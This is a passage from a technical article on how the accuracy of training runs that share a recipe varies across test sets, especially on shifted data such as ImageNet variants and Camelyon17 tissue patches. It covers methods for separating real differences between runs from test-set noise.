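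Splitting the test set works without any such assumption. The two halves share no examples, so independent errors on one half don't affect the other. The covariance between the runs' accuracies on the two halves estimates the genuine variance, and averaging it over every possible equal split gives the same answer as Jordan's estimator. The correlation is easier to interpret but less reliable. With ten runs and no genuine variance, chance alone can produce a correlation of up to about 0.63 in either direction.

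D'Amour and colleagues use a *permutation test*, which estimates how much the accuracies would vary if errors fell at random among the runs. One way to do this is to keep the number of runs that got each image right but choose at random which runs those were. Repeating this many times gives the range of spreads that independent errors would produce. The invented example is small enough to check all 1,296 arrangements of the last four images. A spread at least as large as set A's occurs in 49% of them, and one at least as large as set B's occurs in 1 in 216. The test needs no assumption about the shape of the spread, but its p-value doesn't measure how large the spread is. With 60,000 runs, even a real spread of 0.033 points would be easy to detect, though few developers would care about it.

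Comparing raw standard deviations between a large and a small test set gives weaker evidence of real differences between runs. D'Amour and colleagues tested a classifier of eye diseases on 3,712 standard images and 287 from an unfamiliar camera, and found significantly more variation on the unfamiliar camera. If the images are equally hard, test-set noise alone would be about 3.6 times larger on the small set. Their jackknife standard errors, calculated by repeatedly recomputing a figure with one observation left out, measure the precision of each standard deviation but don't remove the extra noise from the smaller set.

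When a developer wants to compare two particular runs rather than evaluate the recipe, only the examples that exactly one run gets right carry information about the difference. Suppose run 1 scores 82% and run 2 scores 74% on the same 500 images, where only run 1 is right on 60 images and only run 2 is right on 20. The standard error of the 8-point gap is about 1.75 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be test-set noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends such paired comparisons because they can detect smaller differences than comparing two separate error bars. The calculation fails if the developer chose the two runs because they were the best and worst of many, since that choice exaggerates the gap.

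### How far a few runs can go

Most studies have three to ten runs, and a standard deviation estimated from so few runs is very uncertain. If accuracies are normally distributed across runs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from s · √((R − 1)/χ²_high) to s · √((R − 1)/χ²_low), where s is the estimate, R is the number of runs, and χ²_high and χ²_low are the upper and lower 2.5% points of the chi-squared distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom.

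| Number of runs | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.25 |

A standard deviation of 2 points estimated from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 1 to nearly 13 points. So if two papers report standard deviations of 1 point and 3 points from three runs each, the difference is not enough to show that their recipes differ in stability.

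The intervals are too narrow when most runs succeed and a few fail badly. If each run has a 10% chance of collapsing on the shifted data, there is a 35% chance that none of ten runs will collapse.

Test-set noise is much easier to estimate, because each example provides an estimate of variance. Wang simulates five repetitions of a 100-question test with independent answers. Both the variance of the five scores and the average of the single-question variances estimate the noise, but the first estimate has about 500 times the variance of the second. Wang points out that the two agree only when the randomness affects each question separately. This is true when a language model samples its answers at random, but not when a new training seed changes many answers together. In that case, the difference between the two estimates is the covariance that Jordan's estimator measures.

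With few runs, nearly all the uncertainty in the estimator comes from the variance of the accuracies. Suppose that ten runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the single-example variances imply a noise standard deviation of 0.8 points. The estimated real spread between runs is 0.6 points, but its confidence interval extends from zero to about 1.6. If the ten runs had a standard deviation of 4 points with the same noise, the interval would be roughly 2.6 to 7.3. Ten runs are therefore enough to show that a large spread is real, but not to measure it precisely, and they are far too few to detect a small one. On CIFAR-10, total variance exceeds noise variance by less than 6%, and it takes about 2,500 runs for that excess to reach two standard errors.

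More test examples don't make up for having few runs. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports results for 25 training seeds of one image generator, scored by FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.438 between training seeds and 0.137 between repeated evaluations of the same model. Generating ten times as many images would divide the standard deviation between evaluations by about 3 but would not change the one between seeds.

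*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for a fine-tuned language model, with variation between seeds roughly twice the size of the error bar that researchers usually quote. The paper correctly attributes all of this variation to training, since the benchmark and the decoding method were fixed. But some of it may consist of independent changes to single answers, which would average out on a longer benchmark. A raw standard deviation between seeds does not separate these changes from differences that would remain.

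When researchers can train each configuration only a few times, they can pool the runs to estimate how much results vary between runs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) compares 16 configurations of a small language model, with five runs of one configuration and two of each of the others. The five runs contribute four degrees of freedom and each of the 15 pairs contributes one, for a total of 19, as many as 20 runs of a single configuration would give. The pooled standard deviation of the loss was 0.0036. With one run per configuration, that implies a standard error of about 0.0018 for the estimated effect of changing one ingredient. An indirect method that used no repeated runs had estimated this error at 0.0102. Pooling is valid only if all configurations have the same spread between runs, which is doubtful on shifted data when configurations differ in how strongly they favour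 one solution.

For large language models, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much the score varies among the last checkpoints (saved copies) of a single training run, which takes less compute than training several runs. This captures fluctuation late in training. But the checkpoints share the same early history, so comparing them can't show whether different runs would settle on different solutions near the start.

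### Test examples from the same slide or template

Jordan's proofs require test examples drawn independently from the distribution, but many shifted test sets don't meet this requirement. The Camelyon17 test patches come from only ten slides, and other test sets contain many sentences generated from a few templates. Runs tend to get examples from the same slide or template right or wrong together, which inflates the estimate of the real spread between runs.

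Treating related images as independent can be badly misleading. Suppose the four hard images in set B are patches from one slide with an air bubble in it, and only runs 1 and 2 classified them correctly. The four images are then effectively one observation, and the estimate of 21 points depends on it. A permutation test that reassigns the slide as a whole produces the same spread every time, so the p-value rises from 0.005 to 1.

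In a larger test set of ten slides with 200 patches each, about a tenth of all pairs of patches come from the same slide. If the covariance averages 0.01 within a slide and zero between slides, the average over all pairs is about 0.001, and the estimated genuine spread is its square root, 3.2 points. Yet all runs would have the same true accuracy on an unlimited supply of slides from that hospital, so the true spread is zero. Taking 2,000 patches from each slide would leave the estimate at 3.2 points but reduce each run's standard error, making the estimate look more convincing.

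Averaging only the covariances between patches from different slides fixes this problem. For slides of equal size, this is the same as applying the estimator to slides instead of patches, using a run's accuracy on each slide. Splitting the test set by slide works for the same reason, but a random split does not, because it puts patches from the same slide into both halves. Working with slides makes the estimate less precise, because ten slides provide only 45 pairs.

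Bootstrap methods estimate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data, with replacement. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduces the Multi-Bootstrap, which accounts for the pretraining seed, the fine-tuning seed and the finite test set together. For clustered data, the draws should take whole slides or templates, not single examples. Recent work often doesn't account for clustering. Wang notes that his analysis omits Evan Miller's 2024 correction for clustered questions, and that the correction could matter.

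Zhou and colleagues trace most of the instability they found to clustering of this kind. They compared standard test sets with "analysis sets", which probe a particular skill. On one analysis set of numerical reasoning, ten BERT runs had a standard deviation of 3.76 points, and independent errors accounted for only 0.33. Researchers had generated most of the least stable sets from rules, including the HANS test of reading shortcuts. Analysis sets of naturally occurring sentences were far more stable. For one pair of HANS examples, the covariance was 0.278, the highest value that ten runs can produce, so five runs must have got both examples right and the other five both wrong.

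The spread on such sets may still be real, depending on the distribution over which true accuracy is defined. If that distribution is all sentences a fixed list of templates can generate, new sentences from those templates are independent draws, and the estimator correctly detects that runs differ on them. But if a researcher wants to make a claim about a grammatical construction in general, the templates are themselves a small sample, and the same estimate is too high. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the independent and covariance terms separately. This shows how far errors are shared, but explaining why requires knowing how the test set was built.

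### Better in general or better at one hospital

Even a flawless test set from one hospital can't show whether the better run there would also be better elsewhere. To separate a general advantage from a local one, write the true accuracy of run r at hospital h as

average + (effect of run r) + (effect of hospital h) + (interaction of r and h).

The run effect is the advantage a run has at every hospital. The hospital effect is how much harder a hospital's images are for all runs, so it cancels when runs are compared at the same hospital. The interaction is how much better or worse a run does at a particular hospital than those two effects predict. At a single hospital, the genuine variance between runs is the variance of the run effects plus the variance of the interactions, and the two can't be separated there, however many runs or patches are used.

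Testing every run at each of several hospitals can separate run effects shared across hospitals from those specific to one. Across runs, the covariance between accuracies at two hospitals estimates the variance of the shared effects. This is the split-half check with hospitals in place of halves. Test-set noise doesn't inflate the covariance, because the hospitals' test images are different, but it does inflate the variance in accuracy at each hospital. It therefore pulls the correlation towards zero, and an uncorrected correlation makes runs look more specialised to particular hospitals than they are.

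Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, used a design of this type with agents that learn to find a ball in a small grid world. He trained two kinds of network with 30 seeds each and tested every run on the same 64 maps, three times per map with new random actions. The repetitions isolate another source of noise, because these agents can succeed and fail at the same task with the same weights, as can language models that sample their answers. He set negative variance estimates to zero.

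For the simpler network, which has no memory, the estimated variance was 0.0032 for run effects and 0.0184 for interactions between runs and maps, or standard deviations of about 5.7 and 13.6 percentage points. Only about 15% of the genuine variance between runs on a single map would carry over to other maps. Averaging over 64 maps reduces the interaction variance to 0.0003, so run effects account for more than 90% of the remaining genuine variance. These are tiny networks on one task, and the proportions may differ for hospitals, but the results show that a large, real difference between runs on one domain can be a poor guide to their difference on another. Jordan's ImageNet runs showed a similar pattern, with accuracies on different shifted sets mostly almost uncorrelated.

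Whether an experiment needs more seeds or more test maps depends on the claim. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that estimating the gap between his two kinds of network to within 5 points takes 21 seeds if the claim concerns the 64 test maps, but 178 if it concerns new maps. No number of seeds would estimate the simpler network's own success rate on new maps that precisely, because the variation between the 64 maps alone creates more than 5 points of uncertainty.

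The number of test hospitals matters most to a developer choosing a run. Suppose that run effects, which are the same at every hospital, have a standard deviation of 1 point, and run-by-hospital interactions have one of 3 points. Excluding test-set noise, run effects then account for a tenth of the variance between runs at a single hospital and half of the variance when results are averaged over nine.

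## ImageNet models and the accuracy line

On ImageNet, training runs that share a recipe have almost the same true accuracy on ordinary photographs, but small, real differences on unfamiliar kinds of images. Jordan measured this in 2023 by training 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, with identical settings and different seeds. Their average accuracy was 71.0% on ImageNet's validation set, the in-distribution test set here. He then tested every run on four other image collections and used his estimator to remove the test-set noise.

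| Test set | Contents | Genuine spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | Ordinary test photographs | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs collected by the original method | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | Everyday objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings | 0.257 |

If true accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst runs in a typical group of 50 would differ by more than a percentage point on the drawings, but by only about 0.15 points on ordinary photographs.

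The two smallest values in the table are the least certain. On the validation set, the observed standard deviation was 0.118 points, and genuine differences between runs account for only about 8% of the variance. A variance estimated from 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 4.5%, so the genuine spread could be anything from zero to about 0.05 points. ImageNet-V2 has a fifth as many images and therefore more noise, and its 0.071 is no easier to tell apart from zero. The values for the other three sets are much too large for this uncertainty to matter.

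The spreads on ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are all more than five times the spread on the validation set. Lower accuracy alone could explain only a little of this widening, since a fixed gap on the probit scale is about 17% larger in percentage points near 50% accuracy than near 71%.

Jordan sees the contrast between ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch as support for the analysis by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, which attributes such variation to the initial weights. The contrast is consistent with that analysis, but this experiment can't show that the initial weights are the cause because he did not vary them separately.

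### ObjectNet and a larger pretrained network

D'Amour and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2020 with fewer runs and stronger networks. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, 50 times on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned BiT ("Big Transfer") 30 times from the same weights, which had been pretrained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images. The BiT runs differed in their fine-tuning seed and in the distribution used to initialize the newly added weights. There were three such distributions with ten runs each, so strictly speaking the runs follow three recipes.

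| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Average accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Standard deviation on ImageNet (points) | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Standard deviation on ObjectNet (points) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Permutation p-value on ImageNet | 0.203 | 0.474 |
| Permutation p-value on ObjectNet | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Disagreement on ImageNet | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Disagreement on ImageNet, ObjectNet's classes only | 24.5% | 9.4% |
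| Disagreement on ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

The permutation test matters because these standard deviations still include test-set noise. Errors scattered at random among the runs would rarely produce as much variation as was observed on ObjectNet, but could easily produce the variation observed on ImageNet.

The runs could still have differed in quality despite the ImageNet p-values. By Jordan's estimates for ResNet-18, genuine differences between runs raise the standard deviation on the validation set by only about 4%. A standard deviation measured from 50 runs has a standard error of about 10%, so an experiment of this size would almost certainly miss that increase.

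BiT's accuracy on ObjectNet varied more between runs than ResNet-50's, even though BiT is the more accurate network and all its runs began from the same pretrained weights. The three distributions of initial weights may have contributed to this variation. Even so, pretraining on a huge collection of images did not by itself make the runs equally accurate on ObjectNet.

Two ResNet-50 runs predict different labels for half of the ObjectNet images, although the standard deviation of ObjectNet accuracy across runs is only 0.2 points. In many of these disagreements both runs are wrong, which does not affect the difference in accuracy, and others cancel out, as they do on CIFAR-10. ObjectNet is also much harder than ImageNet. Disagreement is about two thirds of the error rate on both datasets for ResNet-50, and about half on both for BiT. Most of the rise in disagreement therefore accompanies a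 general rise in errors, so it is only weak evidence that the runs follow more divergent rules on ObjectNet.

### Why the correlation disappears across seeds

Two studies seem to disagree about whether accuracy on ImageNet predicts accuracy on ImageNet-V2. Across the 219 models that Miller and colleagues tested, the R² between the two accuracies is 0.996. Across Jordan's 1,000 runs, it is below 0.01, and the correlation is not statistically significant.

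The two results are compatible because a correlation depends on how widely the measured quantities vary. Miller and colleagues moved CIFAR-10 models along the accuracy line by training them on 1% to 80% of the data, stopping them after different numbers of epochs, and changing their size and regularisation. These changes can alter in-distribution accuracy a great deal, but a new seed hardly affects it. Most of the small variation between seeds is test-set noise, which can't predict accuracy on other images.

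Jordan's figures for ImageNet-Sketch show how large the effect is. Suppose that the line holds perfectly on average, and that a run with a true advantage of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs has an average advantage of 0.1 points on drawings. Each run also has a deviation on drawings that is unrelated to its in-distribution accuracy. The only thing that the two observed accuracies share is the true in-distribution accuracy, so their covariance is its variance, 0.034². Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

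0.034² / (0.118 × 0.257) ≈ 0.038.

The actual correlation would be even lower, because 0.257 does not include the test-set noise on the drawings. A one-for-one relation between true accuracies would therefore produce an observed correlation of at most about 0.04, or an R² of 0.0015. Chance alone gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.03 with 1,000 runs and about 0.14 with 50 runs.

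The next case changes only how much the models differ in true in-distribution accuracy. The noise, the deviations on drawings and the one-for-one relation stay the same.

| Standard deviation of true in-distribution accuracy (points) | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.034 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.999 |

The last row resembles a comparison of models whose accuracies span tens of points. The deviations are the same size as in the first row, where they completely hide the relation, but they are invisible in the last row.

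The highest possible correlation across seeds rises in proportion to the slope of the line. If a true advantage of 1 point on photographs came with 2 points on drawings, that maximum would be about 0.08. Jordan found statistically significant correlations with validation accuracy for ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. With 1,000 runs, a correlation must be at least about 0.06 in size to be significant, and these are below 0.1 because their R² is below 0.01. If they are positive, they are about as strong as one would expect from the accuracy line.

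The weak correlations rule out one explanation of the spread, that differences on drawings are just larger versions of differences on photographs. If they were, the true accuracies would be perfectly correlated, and the observed correlation would be not far below 0.034/0.118, or 0.29. A correlation of that size would be obvious in 1,000 runs. Unless the genuine spread on the validation set is even smaller than Jordan's estimate, most of the variation on drawings comes from something that in-distribution accuracy doesn't measure.

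D'Amour and colleagues report rank correlations between their networks' ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy of 0.22 for ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.47) and 0.47 for BiT (0.13 to 0.71). The ResNet-50 interval includes zero, so that result is compatible with no relation. The BiT result suggests that some runs were more accurate on both datasets, which could happen if one of the three distributions of initial weights was a slightly better choice. That would be a difference between recipes, which is what the accuracy line describes.

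Researchers still compare correlations across seeds with correlations across models. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies "provenance shift", in which data come from several sources and the relation between source and label changes after training. Using accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples, it found no strong correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy across five runs with different seeds. It contrasts this with the result of Miller and colleagues. With five runs, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and the runs probably covered a narrow range. The result is a reason for caution about using in-distribution scores to choose among seeds, but it is little evidence of whether the line would hold across different models. The toolkit's accuracy on shifted data did follow a clear linear trend with the strength of the shift, which the researchers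 set themselves and could vary widely.

### Luck on one shift rarely carries over to another

Runs differ on ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, so correlations between these three sets are more informative than correlations with the validation set. If some runs had learned generally better features, those runs should do well on all three.

In Jordan's experiment, accuracies on most pairs of test sets were nearly uncorrelated across training runs. The exception was ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, with an R² of 0.14, or a correlation of about 0.37. For every other pair among the five test sets, R² was below 0.01. Between ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, it was 0.001, with a p-value of 0.34.

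Test-set noise weakens these correlations too, but not enough to hide a strong relation. Even if noise made up half the observed variance on each test set, an R² of 0.01 would correspond to a correlation of only 0.2 between true accuracies. Under the same assumption, the correlation between ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R would rise from 0.37 to about 0.75.

After looking through the images, Jordan hypothesizes that the exception arises because ImageNet-R also contains many sketch-like images. The runs that did well on both datasets would then share an advantage on line drawings, which would not imply an advantage on objects photographed from odd angles. Testing ImageNet-R's drawings separately from its other renditions would check this directly.

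A developer who kept whichever of 50 such runs scored best on ImageNet-Sketch could expect to gain at most about 0.6 points on new drawings, between 0.1 and 0.3 points on ImageNet-R, and at most a few hundredths of a point on ObjectNet. Some runs of this network happen to do better on drawings and others on ObjectNet, but there is little sign that any run is generally robust.

### Seeds compared with models

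Accuracy on these natural shifts varies between runs of the same model, but much less than it varies between models. On ObjectNet, BiT is 26 points more accurate than ResNet-50, while the larger of the two models' standard deviations between runs is half a point. No choice of seeds among the 80 runs would come close to reversing that ranking.

Genuine differences between seeds also explain little of the scatter around the accuracy line for ImageNet-V2. If the accuracies of the 219 models have a standard deviation of 8 points, an R² of 0.996 leaves a scatter of about 0.5 points around the line. A genuine spread of 0.071 points between seeds would account for about 2% of the variance of that scatter. Test-set noise and real differences between recipes would account for the rest.

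Seeds matter more when two methods have similar accuracy. The difference in true accuracy between two ResNet-18 runs on ImageNet-Sketch has a standard deviation of 0.36 points. If a researcher trains each method once and finds a half-point gap on this dataset, a lucky seed could easily be the reason.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, a gap of the same size seems to be mostly noise from the choice of test images. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites Picard (2021), who trained 50 ResNet-50 networks and found that their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, with 0.5 points between the best and the worst. This worried Picard because researchers often treat half a point on ImageNet as a significant improvement. But the highest and lowest of 50 normally distributed values with that standard deviation are typically 0.45 points apart,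 and Jordan's estimates suggest that nearly all of the variation is test-set noise. Picard's warning against comparing single scores is still valid, but the best of his 50 networks was probably hardly better than the rest on new photographs.

The spread between ImageNet training runs can be much larger with synthetic corruptions. In *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), eight ResNet-18 runs scored between 68.2% and 68.5% on ImageNet but between 34.2% and 37.6% on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially degraded images.

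The measurements on natural shifts also come from convolutional networks trained in 2020 and 2023. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated them by training a current vision model many times and separating noise from real differences between runs on the same test sets.

### Which benchmarks show the line

Benchmarks that show a clean accuracy line may not test for the reliance on misleading features that could make runs diverge. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift reveals such reliance, and show that the accuracy line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show the line, so they conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for testing robustness to misleading features.

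Stanford HAI's article about this work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, gives the example of training images in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. If a shifted test set changes the cameras but leaves the cows on grass, a run that relies on shape and one that relies on background could still score the same. A small spread between seeds on that test set would therefore not show that the runs had learned the same rule.

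A clean line can also hide groups of images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups with a method called OODSelect. It starts from a table showing which models classify each shifted image correctly. An optimiser then adjusts a weight between 0 and 1 for each image so that, for a chosen number of selected images, the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on those images is as negative as possible.

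One of their benchmarks, Terra Incognita, contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, with one camera location held out for testing. Across the models, the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy at the held-out location was 0.89. On a selected subset of up to 1,000 images, about 16% of the total, the correlation was −0.77. The subset included infrared pictures and partly hidden bobcats, while the images left out included bobcats in daylight in the centre of the frame.

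A search for images that make a correlation negative will find some, so the controls are important. Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one group of models and measured the final correlation on another. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The size of the reversed subsets varied widely. On PACS, which tests object recognition across artistic styles, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower contained only 6% of the images. In an early version of the paper, they wrote that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of combining different kinds of images, but in the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they claimed only that it "can be" one.

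The seven test settings in that study don't include the ImageNet shifts, and its models differ in architecture, pretraining and hyperparameters as well as in seed, so it doesn't measure how much runs of one recipe differ. It does suggest comparing runs on separate groups of images, since a run that does better on infrared pictures and worse on daylight ones can have the same total accuracy as a run with the opposite strengths. Jordan's estimates are for total accuracy on each test set, so they wouldn't show such a difference unless someone applied the estimator to each group separately.

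## Medical images from hospitals and cameras not seen in training

Across Jordan's ResNet-18 runs, the genuine spread in accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images was at most about a quarter of a percentage point. On tissue images from a new hospital, runs of the same training recipe can have a standard deviation about twenty times as large.

### The Camelyon17 task

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) adapted the Camelyon17 data from an earlier competition on detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The data come from 50 scanned slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, on which pathologists outlined the tumour tissue. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into patches of 96 by 96 pixels. A model must classify each patch by whether its central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. Half the patches in each part of the data have tumour in that central area, so a model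 that gives every patch the same label scores 50%.

| Use | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three | 30 | 302,436 |
| In-distribution validation | The same three | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| Shifted validation | A fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| Shifted test | A fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

Thin slices of tissue are almost transparent, so laboratories stain them. The colours depend on the laboratory's chemicals and timing, and scanners record the same colour differently. Patients also differ between hospitals, but earlier work cited by Koh and colleagues suggests staining is the main source of variation in datasets like this one. Training on images from three hospitals can reduce a network's reliance on colour, but three hospitals are a small sample of the possible variation in staining.

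The in-distribution test is unusually easy because its patches come from the same slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches can overlap by two thirds. A high score therefore shows that a network can label new patches from slides used in training, which is easier than labelling new slides from the same hospitals.

Miller and colleagues saw a similar problem in a dataset of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. In one version, some in-distribution test images came from the same bursts of photographs as training images, and the relation between in-distribution and shifted scores was far weaker than in a later version that separated the images by date. In the earlier version, pretrained networks had similarly high in-distribution scores but widely varying scores at new cameras. Miller and colleagues suggest this may be because the test and training images were so similar.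 Some of the agreement between Camelyon17 runs at the training hospitals may likewise arise because the test was too easy to reveal differences between them.

### Ten runs at a new hospital

Koh and colleagues trained the baseline, a 121-layer convolutional network called DenseNet-121, from scratch for up to five epochs with each of ten seeds. They chose the hyperparameters and the stopping point in two ways, by accuracy at the fourth hospital and by accuracy on the in-distribution validation set. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

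| Validation data used for these choices | Training hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth hospital | 93.2 (5.2) | 84.9 (3.1) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| Training hospitals | 98.7 (0.1) | – | 65.8 (4.9) |

The first row is the benchmark's official baseline. Its in-distribution accuracy has a standard deviation of 5.2 points, which is too large to be called consistent, though Koh and colleagues describe it that way. The stopping rule probably explains much of this variation, because it ends each run when accuracy peaks at the fourth hospital, regardless of accuracy at the training hospitals. The rule also makes results at the fourth hospital look more stable than they otherwise would, because each run contributes its best epoch there.

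The second row is better evidence that runs with equal in-distribution accuracy can differ on shifted data. The accuracies of these ten runs are almost equal at the training hospitals but have a standard deviation of 4.9 points at the fifth hospital. If accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of ten such runs would typically be about 15 points apart.

Small differences in in-distribution accuracy could grow into larger ones at the new hospital, because 0.1 points is a larger difference on the probit scale near 99% than near 66%. On that scale, the standard deviations are about 0.03 at the training hospitals and 0.13 at the new one. If the accuracy line had a slope of 1, the in-distribution differences would produce a standard deviation of about 1.1 points at the new hospital, which would account for only 5% of the observed variance. Even if the true in-distribution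 standard deviation were 0.15 points before rounding, the share would be only 11%.

Test-set noise explains even less. With 85,054 patches and an accuracy of 70.3%, the binomial formula gives a maximum standard deviation of

√(0.703 × 0.297 / 85,054) ≈ 0.0016,

or 0.16 points. That is less than 0.1% of the variance in the official baseline, and the share is still only about 0.1% when the choices depend on the training hospitals. Having only ten runs is a much larger source of uncertainty. The 95% intervals for the two standard deviations at the fifth hospital are roughly 4.4 to 11.7 points and 3.4 to 9.0 points, assuming normally distributed accuracies.

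Runs that follow similar rules could still produce a spread of this size. As a made-up example, suppose each network gives every patch a tumour score, scores within each class are normally distributed, and accuracy at the training hospitals is 98.7%. An unfamiliar stain then raises all the scores by the same amount. A rise of 2.7 standard deviations lowers accuracy to about 66%, because the network now classifies most healthy patches as tumour. A rise of 2.4 gives about 72%, and a rise of 3.0 gives about 61%. Modest differences in sensitivity to the stain would therefore change accuracy by several points, even though each run still ranked tumour patches above healthy ones as well as before. Measuring false positives and false negatives separately would show whether this is happening.

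### More robust training and one extra slide

Koh and colleagues also tried three methods that use hospital labels during training to make networks more robust. CORAL trains the network to produce internal features with similar statistics at every hospital, IRM penalises features that would need a different classifier at each hospital, and Group DRO minimises error at the training hospital where it is currently highest. None of the methods improved accuracy at the fifth hospital or made it more stable.

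| Training method | Mean accuracy at the fifth hospital | Standard deviation across ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.3% | 6.4 points |
| Group DRO | 68.4% | 7.3 points |
| IRM | 64.2% | 8.1 points |
| CORAL | 59.5% | 7.7 points |

The 10.8-point gap between ordinary training and CORAL has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to the choice of seeds. But if accuracies are normally distributed, a researcher who trained each method once would find CORAL more accurate than ordinary training about one time in seven, and Group DRO more accurate than ordinary training about 42% of the time. Koh and colleagues ask for ten seeds in submissions to the Camelyon17 leaderboard, compared with three for most of their other datasets.

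In another experiment, they moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training data, where it made up less than 2% of the patches, and tested on the other nine. Average accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which is good evidence that the shift causes the low accuracy, rather than the images being hard for any network.

The extra slide did not make the runs' accuracies more alike. Their standard deviation was 6.3 points without the slide and 9.8 with it, though with ten runs of each kind, that increase could easily be chance. A little data from the new hospital can raise average accuracy a great deal while accuracy still varies widely between runs.

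### Why other datasets show less spread

Koh and colleagues question whether shifts generally increase the spread between runs. Across eight of their ten datasets, the standard deviation averaged 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 in distribution, which they consider comparable. They left out the other two because the shifted score in those datasets comes from a smaller group of examples and naturally varies more. They suggest the spread may be similar because every dataset has several training domains, such as hospitals or cameras, and a shifted validation set.

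That comparison understates the contrast on Camelyon17, because it includes the in-distribution spread of 5.2 points from runs stopped based on accuracy at the fourth hospital. When stopping is based on in-distribution accuracy instead, the spread is 0.1 points in distribution and 4.9 on shifted data. The other datasets don't show a similar pattern. Under the same procedure, classifiers of wildlife photographs had a standard deviation of 2.0 points in distribution and 0.6 at new camera locations.

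RxRx1, another biomedical dataset, consists of microscope images of human cells, and the task is to recognise which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. Temperature, chemical concentrations and other conditions vary slightly between batches of experiments, so images from a new batch look different. Accuracy fell from 35.9% on familiar batches to 29.9% on new ones, but the standard deviation across three runs was 0.4 points on both. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but the upper end of its 95% interval on new batches, about 2.5 points, is still below the lower end for Camelyon17, 3.4 points.

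RxRx1 has 33 training batches and the wildlife dataset has 243 training cameras, while Camelyon17 has three training hospitals. More variety in the training data may reduce the differences between seeds on shifted data, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to establish this. The wildlife and RxRx1 networks also started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, while the Camelyon17 networks started from random weights. A more direct test would vary the number of training hospitals while keeping the total number of patches fixed.

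### Ten slides from one hospital

The noise bound of 0.16 points accounts only for errors that are independent between patches. Errors that a run makes across a whole slide are unlikely to average out over ten slides, so the differences between runs might not persist on other slides.

The size of the measured spread makes it less likely that such errors are the full explanation. Suppose each run has its own random advantage or disadvantage on each slide, independent of how it does on the others. If the ten slides contributed equally, a standard deviation of 4.9 points in the average would require one of about 15 points on each slide. Slides with larger tumours contribute more patches, so the average may behave more like one over five equal slides, which would require only about 11 points. Networks this unreliable could vary that much. But all ten slides were stained and scanned at the same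 hospital, so it seems more likely that a run that does badly on one slide does badly on most of them.

Averaging the covariances between patches from different slides would settle the question. The dataset records which slide each patch came from, so anyone who retrains the networks can compute this average.

Miller and colleagues used a simulation to test the effect of having many similar images in a test set. They trained classifiers to tell aeroplanes from cats in CIFAR-10, then built test sets of 10,000 images by repeatedly altering a smaller number of originals. With only one or two originals per class, in-distribution and shifted accuracy were very poorly correlated. With 100 or 500, the correlation was much stronger and the models varied much less. Repetition in the training set weakened the correlation far less, and R² was 0.89 even with two originals per class.

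The simulation shows that similar test images can produce scatter like that on Camelyon17, but it doesn't show that they caused the scatter there. A tissue slide contains much more variety than altered copies of one photograph, so ten slides aren't equivalent to ten images. The simulated models also differed in more than their seeds.

The official baseline's stopping rule favoured high accuracy at the fourth hospital in every run, so results from that hospital can't be used to judge whether some runs are better in general.

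### Seeds and recipes on the accuracy plot

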